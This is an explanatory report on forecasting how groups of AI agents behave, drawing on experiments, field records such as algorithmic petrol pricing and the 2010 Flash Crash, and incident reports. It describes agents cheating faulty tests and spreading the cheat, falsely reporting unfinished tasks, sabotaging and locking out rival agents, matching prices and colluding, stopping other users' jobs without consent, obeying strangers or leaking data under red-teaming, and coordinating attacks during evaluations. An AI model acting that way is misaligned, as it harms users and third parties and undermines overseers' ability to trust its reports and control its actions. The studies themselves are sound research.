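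Showing that an outcome is consistent takes more runs than these studies report. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times. Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" and say that its general character was the same each time. If five independent runs all end the same way, the true chance of a different ending could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a chance above 5% takes 59 runs with the same ending. That many runs is practical for a short negotiation but would take a great deal of computing for a 15-day town with ten agents.

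Agreement with real outcomes is the quality with the least evidence behind it. Bansal and colleagues compare their market with the best result possible within the simulation, and Akkil and colleagues compare their towns with one another. Neither group compares its simulation with a deployed system. A developer could make that comparison by publishing a simulated forecast before a release, along with a simple alternative such as "the same as last month", and checking which came closer to the actual outcome. The staged releases that Reid and colleagues recommend would allow several such comparisons, although results from a small stage may differ from those of a large one.

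One correct forecast would be weak evidence that the simulator works. If each release can go one of two equally likely ways, someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of being right at least 8 times out of 10. A developer would therefore need to record forecasts in advance for around ten releases, and get at least eight right, to have reasonable evidence that the simulator works. The releases would also have to be similar enough that success with one is evidence about the next.

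## Controlled experiments on groups of current AI agents

Running the same group many times from the same starting point shows how much its outcomes vary by chance. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 language models and 168,480 agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted the 2006 Music Lab experiment, in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs from separate online markets. Most of these markets showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

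### Parallel worlds

Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The agents had different ages, countries and favourite genres, and they acted one after another. For each model, 1,440 agents worked in an *independent world*, where they learned nothing about the others' choices. Another 16 worlds had 720 agents each. In eight of these, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, with the titles in random order (weak influence). In the other eight, the most recommended songs also came first in the list (strong influence). All counts started at zero, and no information passed between worlds.

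A song's *market share* is its fraction of all the recommendations in its world. If pⱼ(i) is the share of song i in world j, the *unpredictability* is

U = the average of |pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i)| over all songs i and all pairs of worlds j and k.

Eight worlds make 28 pairs. For the independent world, Hashemi and colleagues repeatedly split the 1,440 agents into two random halves and compared the halves. With 48 songs, 24 × U is the average fraction of one world's recommendations that would have to move to other songs to match another world's shares.

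Across the 13 models, U averaged 0.0028 when agents judged alone, which means about 7% of the recommendations would have to move. Under strong influence, U averaged 0.0239, and about 57% would have to move. A forecaster who had precisely measured how agents judge the songs on their own would have predicted almost the same hits in every world.

A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose two equally good songs start with one recommendation each, and each new agent recommends a song with probability equal to that song's share of the recommendations so far. After 720 agents, the first song's share is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, and it differs between two worlds by 33 percentage points on average. If the 720 agents toss fair coins instead, the average difference is about 2 points. Adding more agents shrinks the 2-point difference but not the 33-point one.

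Groups of non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as the people in Music Lab. Groups of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were only slightly more unpredictable than people on average. Under strong social influence, groups of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people. Models with higher scores on a general capability index also had a smaller rise in unpredictability (U) over their independent baseline, with a rank correlation of about −0.7. Newer models might therefore be less unpredictable, but the reasoning models in this sample were mostly also the more capable ones, so the data can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of capability. The comparison with people is rough, because they listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics.

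Lowering the temperature from the usual 1.0 to 0.7, which makes a model's choice of words less random, did not make the non-reasoning groups more predictable. Their U was 0.0292 at 1.0 and 0.0306 at 0.7. The variation seems to come mainly from agents following earlier agents rather than from each agent's own randomness.

The outcome also became easier to predict soon after a run began. The next table covers strong influence. The first column of figures compares the songs' shares with their shares in the independent world. The second compares the choices of the first 30 agents in each world with those of all later agents.

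| Population | Correlation with independent judgment | Correlation between first 30 and later agents |
|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.118 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4o | 0.673 | 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0.889 |

For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the rest of the run better than the songs' appeal did. A forecaster who can wait for those agents, 4% of the total, to act may therefore predict well, even if no forecast made before the start would have worked.

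The effects of early chance events also tended to last among agents. In the experiment with people, later downloads moved back towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds, but the average change among agents under strong influence was close to zero. A longer run might have given a different result.

### Why copies are easy to guess and fail together

Agents can also make the same choice without seeing each other's choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running on the same model, that started work on a computer game at the same moment. Each had to name its own line of work in the shared code, and 18 of the 30 chose "mvp-game-loop". Guessing that name for every agent would have been right 60% of the time, though the number of possible names is practically unlimited.

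Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this similarity in 16 models. They asked pairs of agents and pairs of people to name something, such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. When matching answers earned a reward, copies of a model matched 72% of the time and people 31%. When different answers earned the reward, copies matched 27% of the time and people 3.5%. The models often wrote, correctly, that an obscure answer would be best, but copies then tended to pick the same one. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern to a smaller degree.

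The damage from such a match depends on the situation. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one in 20,000. Frequent requests may well help a single agent whose rivals ask rarely, so the habit could look harmless or even useful in a test of one agent.

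Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, studied the same problem with two simulated servers. Server A had just recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down. Nine agents each had one job left and one round to finish it. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish eight. All nine agents saw a record of a job that had just succeeded at A.

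Four of the five models sent almost every job to A and finished about six jobs. Each agent had read the evidence correctly, but they left B almost unused. Agents that each chose A independently with probability 0.74 would have finished 7.40 jobs on average. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to B and finished 4.9.

A forecaster could have predicted these failures. The agents chose simultaneously from identical prompts, so Ezaki and colleagues could estimate the probability of each choice and calculate the group's result from those probabilities. In the conditions where choices varied, the calculation was off by only 0.06 jobs on average. This method, measuring a response function, worked because no agent could react to another.

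The calculation also requires knowing which inputs the agents share. Ezaki and colleagues added an unexplained number to each prompt. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each agent saw a different one. Across all the groups, the two conditions used exactly the same set of prompts.

| Model | Numbers in a group | Choices of A (of 216) | Average jobs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
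| GPT-6.1 Sol | same | 160 | 5.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | different | 158 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | same | 142 | 5.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | different | 144 | 7.25 |

Testing agents one at a time would have given the same result for both kinds of group, because individual choices were almost identical in the two. The groups differed only in whether those choices were correlated. Different numbers had little or no effect on two other models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which kept sending nearly everything to A.

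A formula in Ross, So and colleagues (2026), *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explains why adding agents does not cure this. Suppose each of N agents makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

As a group of agents grows, their independent errors average out, but the errors they share remain. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading decisions and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining part had a variance of 0.021 for one model, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. With 100 agents, the typical error of the average would be about seven times as large as if their errors were independent.

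In a simulated market, similarity among the agents helped when their information was good. The price followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every agent read the same false commentary, the price strayed further from the true value as the share of language models grew. When all the traders were language models, the error was five to seven times its baseline level.

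Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models made more strongly correlated errors, though the evidence is thin because it comes from only seven models. Hashemi and colleagues found that groups of more capable models were more predictable. These results are compatible, because a capable model may be less influenced by other agents' choices and still make the same mistakes as they do. Groups of such models would then end in much the same way each time, which would make them easier to forecast but no safer.

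Similar agents can also hurt people outside the group. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Testing a seller against fixed prices would miss this behaviour, because the seller would have no rival to match and could gain only by undercutting. Anthropic presents the prices, the job queue and the shared name as examples, without rates over many runs, so they show what can happen but not how often.

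### Conflicting instructions

For one kind of conflict, Anthropic did run enough repetitions to estimate rates. It assigned three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, so at most one could succeed. At the start, no copy had any information about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work. All the tested models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome. In some, one agent locked the others out. In others, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the conflict never ended.

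With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or not at all. After 120 runs, Mythos 5's true rate of truces in this setting is very likely above 94%. Most simulations of whole markets or towns are run only a handful of times, so they support much weaker forecasts.

But the forecast covers only how a run ends. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access, so a run that ended well could still include serious damage. All three agents also ran on the same model, which makes a truce easier than it might be between unrelated agents. A test with one agent and one instruction would have measured how well the model rewrites programs, but would not have revealed any of these outcomes.

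Agents with a common goal can do badly too. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts that, combined, favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, and groups running on the other models in 17% to 36%. When groups chose wrongly, agents either had not shared what they alone knew or had not insisted on it once the others agreed.

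### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether a developer who finds that a model almost never breaks a rule can expect the same of a group of its copies. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with automatic tests, one of which was faulty and failed every correct solution. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned whatever answer the faulty test expected.

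Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Based on the test of single agents, a developer would have expected about seven cheats per hundred agents, whatever the size of the team. That forecast could hold until the first accepted cheat appeared and then be wrong by a factor of 13. The group can take two very different courses depending on a rare early event, as with the songs.

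Part of the difference between lone agents and teams came from the instructions rather than the teammates. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A developer could have found this part of the problem by testing one agent with the team's exact instructions.

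One could also show a lone agent a teammate's cheat and measure how it responds, but the result would depend on details such as who wrote the cheat. Agents copied a cheat in 48 of 84 cases when another agent had written it, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had written it. A tester who writes the example by hand may therefore greatly underestimate how fast a real cheat would spread.

Catching the cheat deterred only some agents from copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still copied it, compared with 96% when the acceptance stood. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats in the record also cheated. Agents could still learn how to pass the test from the rejected code.

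Warnings from honest agents worked better, but mainly if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed that the system had accepted it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels showing what the system had accepted. One agent in each network was designed to always cheat. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after this agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. The networks then moved on to a second problem, and none of 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating can therefore spread through a network on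 one task but not on the next, even with the same model, so the rate of spread measured on one problem is a poor forecast for another.

Models also differed widely. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also found that cheating passes between coding agents, even from small open models to stronger commercial ones. In their experiments, as Vaid notes, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Opus 5.5's resistance does not extend to all Claude models.

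The largest gap in this evidence is that Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Forecasting what would happen in a real deployment also requires estimating how often a cheat would arise, be accepted and reach other agents in ordinary work.

### Safety problems that nobody owns

A team of agents can do something that each agent would have avoided alone, even if no agent breaks a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine copies, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the single agent and the team each had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

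The agents could not both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the budget, so they had to decide how much safety to give up. Treating a patient costs 4,000 dollars and discharging one costs 500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least 1,445 dollars per patient. Staying within the budget means treating no more than 14, so the program would miss at least half of the cases.

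In a second task, the agents wrote a program to recommend news articles. The program had to attract many views while showing little misinformation, but the most viewed articles were mostly false. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The table shows how many percentage points the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's. For the first task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and for the second, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

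| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

A developer has to test the team on the task it will do. Testing Mythos Preview alone would have led a developer to expect a fairly careful sepsis program, but the team's program caught far fewer patients. Testing a team on the news task would not have helped either, because the model with the smallest gap there had the largest gap on sepsis.

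Srinivasan and colleagues examined whether *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others, could explain why teams scored lower on safety than single agents. They used a language model to check whether any agent in each run had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but the difference was only 4 points among runs that were alike in these three respects.

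This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers observed the three behaviours rather than assigning them at random. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only about 16% of the gap, so other factors must explain most of it. The study also covers only Claude models, and the gaps might differ for another company's models.

Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's score by 32 points, putting it above the single agent's. Forecasters can therefore look at whether any agent in a team has both the job and the authority to check the finished product.

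### A separate agent for each user

The agents in these programming tasks had a common employer, but agents that meet in shops and booking systems usually serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when such agents share a limited resource. They tested five models in 77 scenarios and compared teams in which each user had an agent with a *coordinator*, a single agent that served all the users. They chose tasks that current models can do when working for one person, so tests with a single user would mostly predict success and miss the competition between users.

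In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. A team whose agents could message each other achieved 30%, and a team without messaging achieved 7%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once. In teams of 16, only 10% and 25% did. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those running Opus 5 never did. Predictions would therefore have been wrong if they extrapolated from a small team or assumed that all models fail in the same way.

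Communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic, up to 52 agents tried to fit urgent patients into a full calendar. Opus 5 teams that could send messages placed the urgent patient and rebooked the person displaced in 69.5% of cases, compared with 81.0% for teams without messages, which were probably helped by patient notes that all the agents could read. The failures came partly from how the agents understood their job. They gave many of the patients they failed to place a later appointment or advised them to go elsewhere. When Paliskara and colleagues firmly told the agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives, success in teams with messages rose to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

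The remedies differed by setting. For the computing budget, adding an agent that ranked all the jobs by value helped most, and teams of four or eight then did better than the coordinator. In a third setting, where agents placed a group order or booked a trip together, putting one agent in charge of the final payment made no difference.

The problem there was that agents often paid before a relevant message reached them. In each scenario, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Someone had sent that request to the paying agent in at least 94% of completed orders and bookings, but it had reached the agent's working text before payment in only 47% to 67%. The final order or booking met the request in 56% to 68% of cases when it arrived in time, and in 19% to 36% when it did not. Testing a single agent could not have revealed this problem, because it depends on whether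 one agent pays before another's message arrives.

Paliskara and colleagues then repeated the failed runs with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. For Opus 5, 73% of these runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they repeated the failed runs without changing anything. One failed run was therefore weak evidence that the same group, with the same users and the same request, would fail again.

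## What deployed agents have done

Field records usually cover a single run, so they are most useful to a forecaster when they contain a natural comparison, such as many similar markets in which the agents face different counterparties. Petrol stations provide a large comparison of this kind, although they used pricing programs rather than language models.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Software that automatically sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. It learns from costs, sales and competitors' prices, and its developers say most stations let it set prices without human approval. Stations must report every price change in real time, so the programs can track one another's prices closely and researchers have a detailed record.

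In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this record to study *margins*, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. Stations without a local competitor did not increase their margins after adopting the software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. In an earlier draft, Assad and colleagues (2021) estimated that margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, if both stations adopted, and found no change if only one did.

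A chain that tried the software at one station per town would therefore have seen no effect on margins, but that result would not have held once its rivals had the software too. A short trial at every station in a town could also have misled the chain, because margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that firms rarely disclose how they set prices, so the researchers had to infer which stations used the software. In the 2021 draft, they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They found the week of the sharpest break in each measure and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About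 30% of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) describe a later version with four measures, including responses to oil prices and the weather, under which only about 20% of stations counted as adopters.

The timing of the breaks suggests that the method mostly works, but a station might also change its habits because it has a new manager or its rival has changed. Errors matter most in the comparison that requires the labels for both stations to be right. If 80% of the stations labeled as adopters really had the software, and the errors were independent, both labels would be right in only 64% of the markets where both stations seemed to have adopted.

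Adopters might also differ from other stations in ways that affect margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology, and its decision should not depend on one station's circumstances. The method would still fail if brands changed other parts of their pricing policy when they introduced the software.

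The estimates also changed as the study developed. The next table includes a 2020 working paper by Assad and the announcement of a talk Ershov gave for MSI (2024), a marketing research institute.

| Version | Average rise for adopters | Rise where all competitors adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2020 | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| Draft, 2021 | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Clark and Ershov, 2023 | 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |
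| MSI talk, 2024 | not given | 30% (two or three stations) |

In every version, the effect is larger where all the competitors adopt, so a forecaster can rely on that pattern more than on any one percentage.

### How pricing programs might keep prices high

Fast reactions could explain why margins rise only when both competing stations use pricing software. Suppose two stations each earn 100 euros an hour when both charge a high price and 60 when both charge a low one, and a station that undercuts its rival earns 150 until the rival responds. If the rival takes 24 hours to respond and both then charge the low price for another 24, undercutting gains 24 × 50 = 1,200 euros and costs 24 × 40 = 960, for a net profit of 240. If the rival's program responds after five minutes, undercutting gains only about 4 euros and still costs 960. A station can therefore profit by undercutting a rival that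 lacks the software, but not one that has it.

The German data fit this account. Assad and colleagues found that when both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to answer a price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. They add that they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively.

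Simulations had suggested that programs could learn such behaviour by themselves. Emilio Calvano and colleagues published a 2020 simulation using *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. According to Assad and colleagues' summary, the simulated sellers learned to charge more than competitive prices and to punish rivals that undercut them, but this could take a long time, which is consistent with the year's delay in Germany.

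Sara Fish and colleagues reported a similar result for language models in 2024. Their simulated sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. Real sellers keep their instructions private, so an outsider would find it hard to use this result to forecast a particular market. More recently, Anthropic's sellers matched one another's prices from a public list, which suggests that the behaviour is not limited to older models.

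Economists have several objections to reading such simulations as forecasts. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that how much prices rise depends on the sophistication of the program's design. Other researchers found that better forecasts of demand can make undercutting more tempting, which would lower prices. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai showed that programs may charge too much because they make correlated mistakes while searching for the best price. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed that prices can rise without collusion when firms choose pricing programs instead of prices.

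These explanations lead to different forecasts. Better software might remove high margins if they come from mistakes, but faster software would make them more secure if they come from quick retaliation. The increase in immediate price cuts supports the retaliation explanation, though a simple rule to match any lower price would produce much the same data.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether competing stations used the same software. Clark and Ershov point out that one program serving several competitors could coordinate their prices using data from all of them. The software company would then be the real player, as with the AI providers that advise clients on both sides. Margins in a town might fall if its stations later switched to different suppliers, whereas two independent programs that had each learned to retaliate might keep margins high. They propose a census of pricing software,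 which would let researchers compare the two cases.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

Financial markets keep much better records of who traded with whom, but even these could not fully explain the crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by roughly 1,000 points in about four and a half minutes, with no news to account for the fall, and recovered nearly all the loss in the next fifteen minutes.

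At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment company had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price, so it would sell faster whenever other traders became more active, even if they were only passing the same contracts back and forth.

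FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report's finding that, near the bottom of the crash, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, that trading alone would call for selling about 2,400 more contracts.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much each traded and whether it built up a large position. The table leaves out small traders, who accounted for less than 1% of the volume.

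| Class of trader | What it did during the crash |
|---|---|
| Fundamental sellers and buyers (accounts that ended the day with large positions) | The sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than the buyers bought |
| Opportunistic traders (accounts that moved in and out of positions more slowly than the two classes below) | Bought most of the excess, probably while selling shares in other markets |
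| High-frequency traders (16 accounts) | Bought at first, then sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell further |
| Market makers (about 190 accounts that also bought and sold all day, but less often) | Bought as prices fell and held on until trading paused |

The high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed the excess. By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic rule then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices started to recover when trading resumed.

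Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders and market makers traded differently as prices fell. The second-by-second relation between price changes and holdings was much the same as on the three previous days for high-frequency traders, but it changed for market makers. Someone who had measured the high-frequency programs earlier that week could have predicted their reactions quite well and still not have foreseen the crash, because the same reactions had very different consequences when the sell program was larger than the market could absorb.

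The sell program alone doesn't explain the crash either. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), one of the regulator's commissioners, concluded that "there was no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled traders all day, and buyers were already becoming scarce when the program started.

The links between markets may also have failed. Menkveld (2017) explains that traders who buy in one market and quickly resell in others normally connect a large seller to buyers in other markets. If these traders withdraw, the seller can reach only the buyers in its own market. The underlying study, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, calls its evidence for this suggestive.

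Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, compared the day of the crash with 9 August 2011, when traders were similarly nervous and the exchange handled a record number of messages. Prices followed a similar path in the same hour but did not crash, so heavy message traffic and nervous traders were not enough to cause a crash. They concluded that the large sale combined with the market conditions on the day of the crash could explain it.

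Aldrich and colleagues also considered a London trader whom US authorities had accused of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he did not intend to carry out. His orders were far from the current price, and such orders normally have almost no effect on later prices, so the researchers thought it highly unlikely that the orders caused the crash. But they could not rule out that some programs reacted to the orders, because they had no access to the programs' code.

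The recovery also has more than one possible explanation. Reports of trades in a related fund began arriving late as the crash started, and shortly after the five-second pause, the reporting system started to label them as delayed. Traders may have been reassured by the pause, or by the labels, which showed them which prices were out of date. With only one crash to study, Aldrich and colleagues could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the labels.

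### A market that ran four times

Anthropic avoided this problem in a small market by running several copies of the market at once. In *Project Deal* (2026), language-model agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025. A Claude model first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell or buy. Each agent then had a budget of 100 dollars and a week to write advertisements, haggle and close deals without consulting the employee it represented.

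Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of running on Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5. The employees learned only afterwards which copy counted. It was one of the all-Opus markets. Its agents had made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

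Because the same people offered the same things in each copy, Anthropic could see how an item's price changed with the agents. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for 65 dollars when Opus was the seller and 38 when Haiku was. Across items that sold at least twice, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was 12 dollars.

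If these two effects add, they almost cancel when both sides use Opus, and the price is only 23 cents higher than between two Haiku agents. An owner who upgrades from Haiku can therefore expect better prices, but loses the advantage over other traders once they upgrade too. Anthropic never ran a market with only Haiku agents, so the comparison between all-Opus and all-Haiku trades is calculated rather than observed.

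Comparing average prices exaggerates the effect. Opus sellers got an average of 24.18 dollars from Haiku buyers and 18.63 dollars from Opus buyers, a gap of 5.55 dollars, but the two groups of deals involved different items. The estimate of 2.45 dollars is based on prices for the same item, although it could still be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

The owners' instructions mattered less than the model. Agents whose owners asked them to bargain hard did not get significantly better prices, once Anthropic accounted for those owners' higher asking prices. A forecaster who relied on customer satisfaction would have missed most of the difference in price, because owners couldn't reliably tell which model had served them better. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results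 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

The employees were volunteers who knew one another, nobody had much reason to cheat, and both models came from the same company. The price differences are therefore weak evidence about markets where businesses design their agents to exploit others. The experimental method is more widely useful, because running the same market with different counterparties measures how much outcomes depend on them, which can't be learned from an ordinary record of sales.

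### Agents that strangers tried to break

In a February 2026 study, *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested how AI agents dealt with hostile counterparties. They gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own computers, and let them talk to people and to one another on two chat servers. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

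The study describes eleven cases in which they succeeded. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners or gave away private information. One agent had agreed to keep a stranger's secret. When the stranger asked it to delete the email containing the secret, the agent reset its email program and lost access to its own mail. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of its computer showed that it had not.

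Other failures happened without an attacker. One owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered. A test with a single message would not have revealed this.

Contact between agents had mixed effects on safety. Shapira and colleagues report that unsafe practices spread between agents, but also that agents coordinated over a suspicious request to see their configuration files. They describe four other attacks that the agents resisted, including an attempt to make them falsify data. A forecaster therefore can't assume that connecting agents always makes them less safe or always makes them safer.

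The researchers wanted to know whether serious failures were possible, which one example is enough to prove. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They also let untrusted people contact the agents directly, which the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, warns against. An owner who followed that advice would expose the agent to far fewer attacks of this kind.

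People started most of the agents' actions, partly because the software's scheduling often failed during the first part of the study. The agents rarely set up tasks for themselves even after an update fixed this. The two weeks therefore provide more evidence about how agents respond to determined strangers than about how they deal with one another on their own.

### Coordination that nobody requested

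In August 2026, two incidents became public in which AI agents had acted together without being instructed to. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs, and that Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack on an open-source software project.

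Researchers had warned of this kind of event in a survey of multi-agent risks that the Cooperative AI Foundation announced in 2025. They wrote that groups of agents might develop dangerous goals or abilities that no single member had. They gave no probability or date, and did not say which models or tests would be involved. Their warning was a good reason to look for coordination, but it was not specific enough to be scored as a forecast.

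It is still unclear how much the OpenAI agents influenced one another. Anderson thinks the agents that joined in may already have been inclined to cheat. If so, the group gave them a justification more than a new aim. For the evaluation, OpenAI had switched off some of its monitoring and used models that refused fewer requests, so the incident is weak evidence about its ordinary products.

Most testing assumes that separate runs are independent, and both incidents undermine that assumption. If a hundred agents complete a test without trouble and none could affect another, that is good evidence that trouble is rare. But if the agents can communicate, the hundred runs may amount to a single run of one large group, and testers no longer know which agents belong to the group they are testing.

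### What case reports leave out

A list of incidents doesn't show how often agents fail. Ten reported failures would mean a rate of 1% if there were a thousand deployments but 0.0001% if there were ten million, and the number of deployments is often secret. The list also leaves out failures that nobody noticed or that a company kept to itself. If reports double in a year, agents may have become less reliable, more numerous or easier to monitor.

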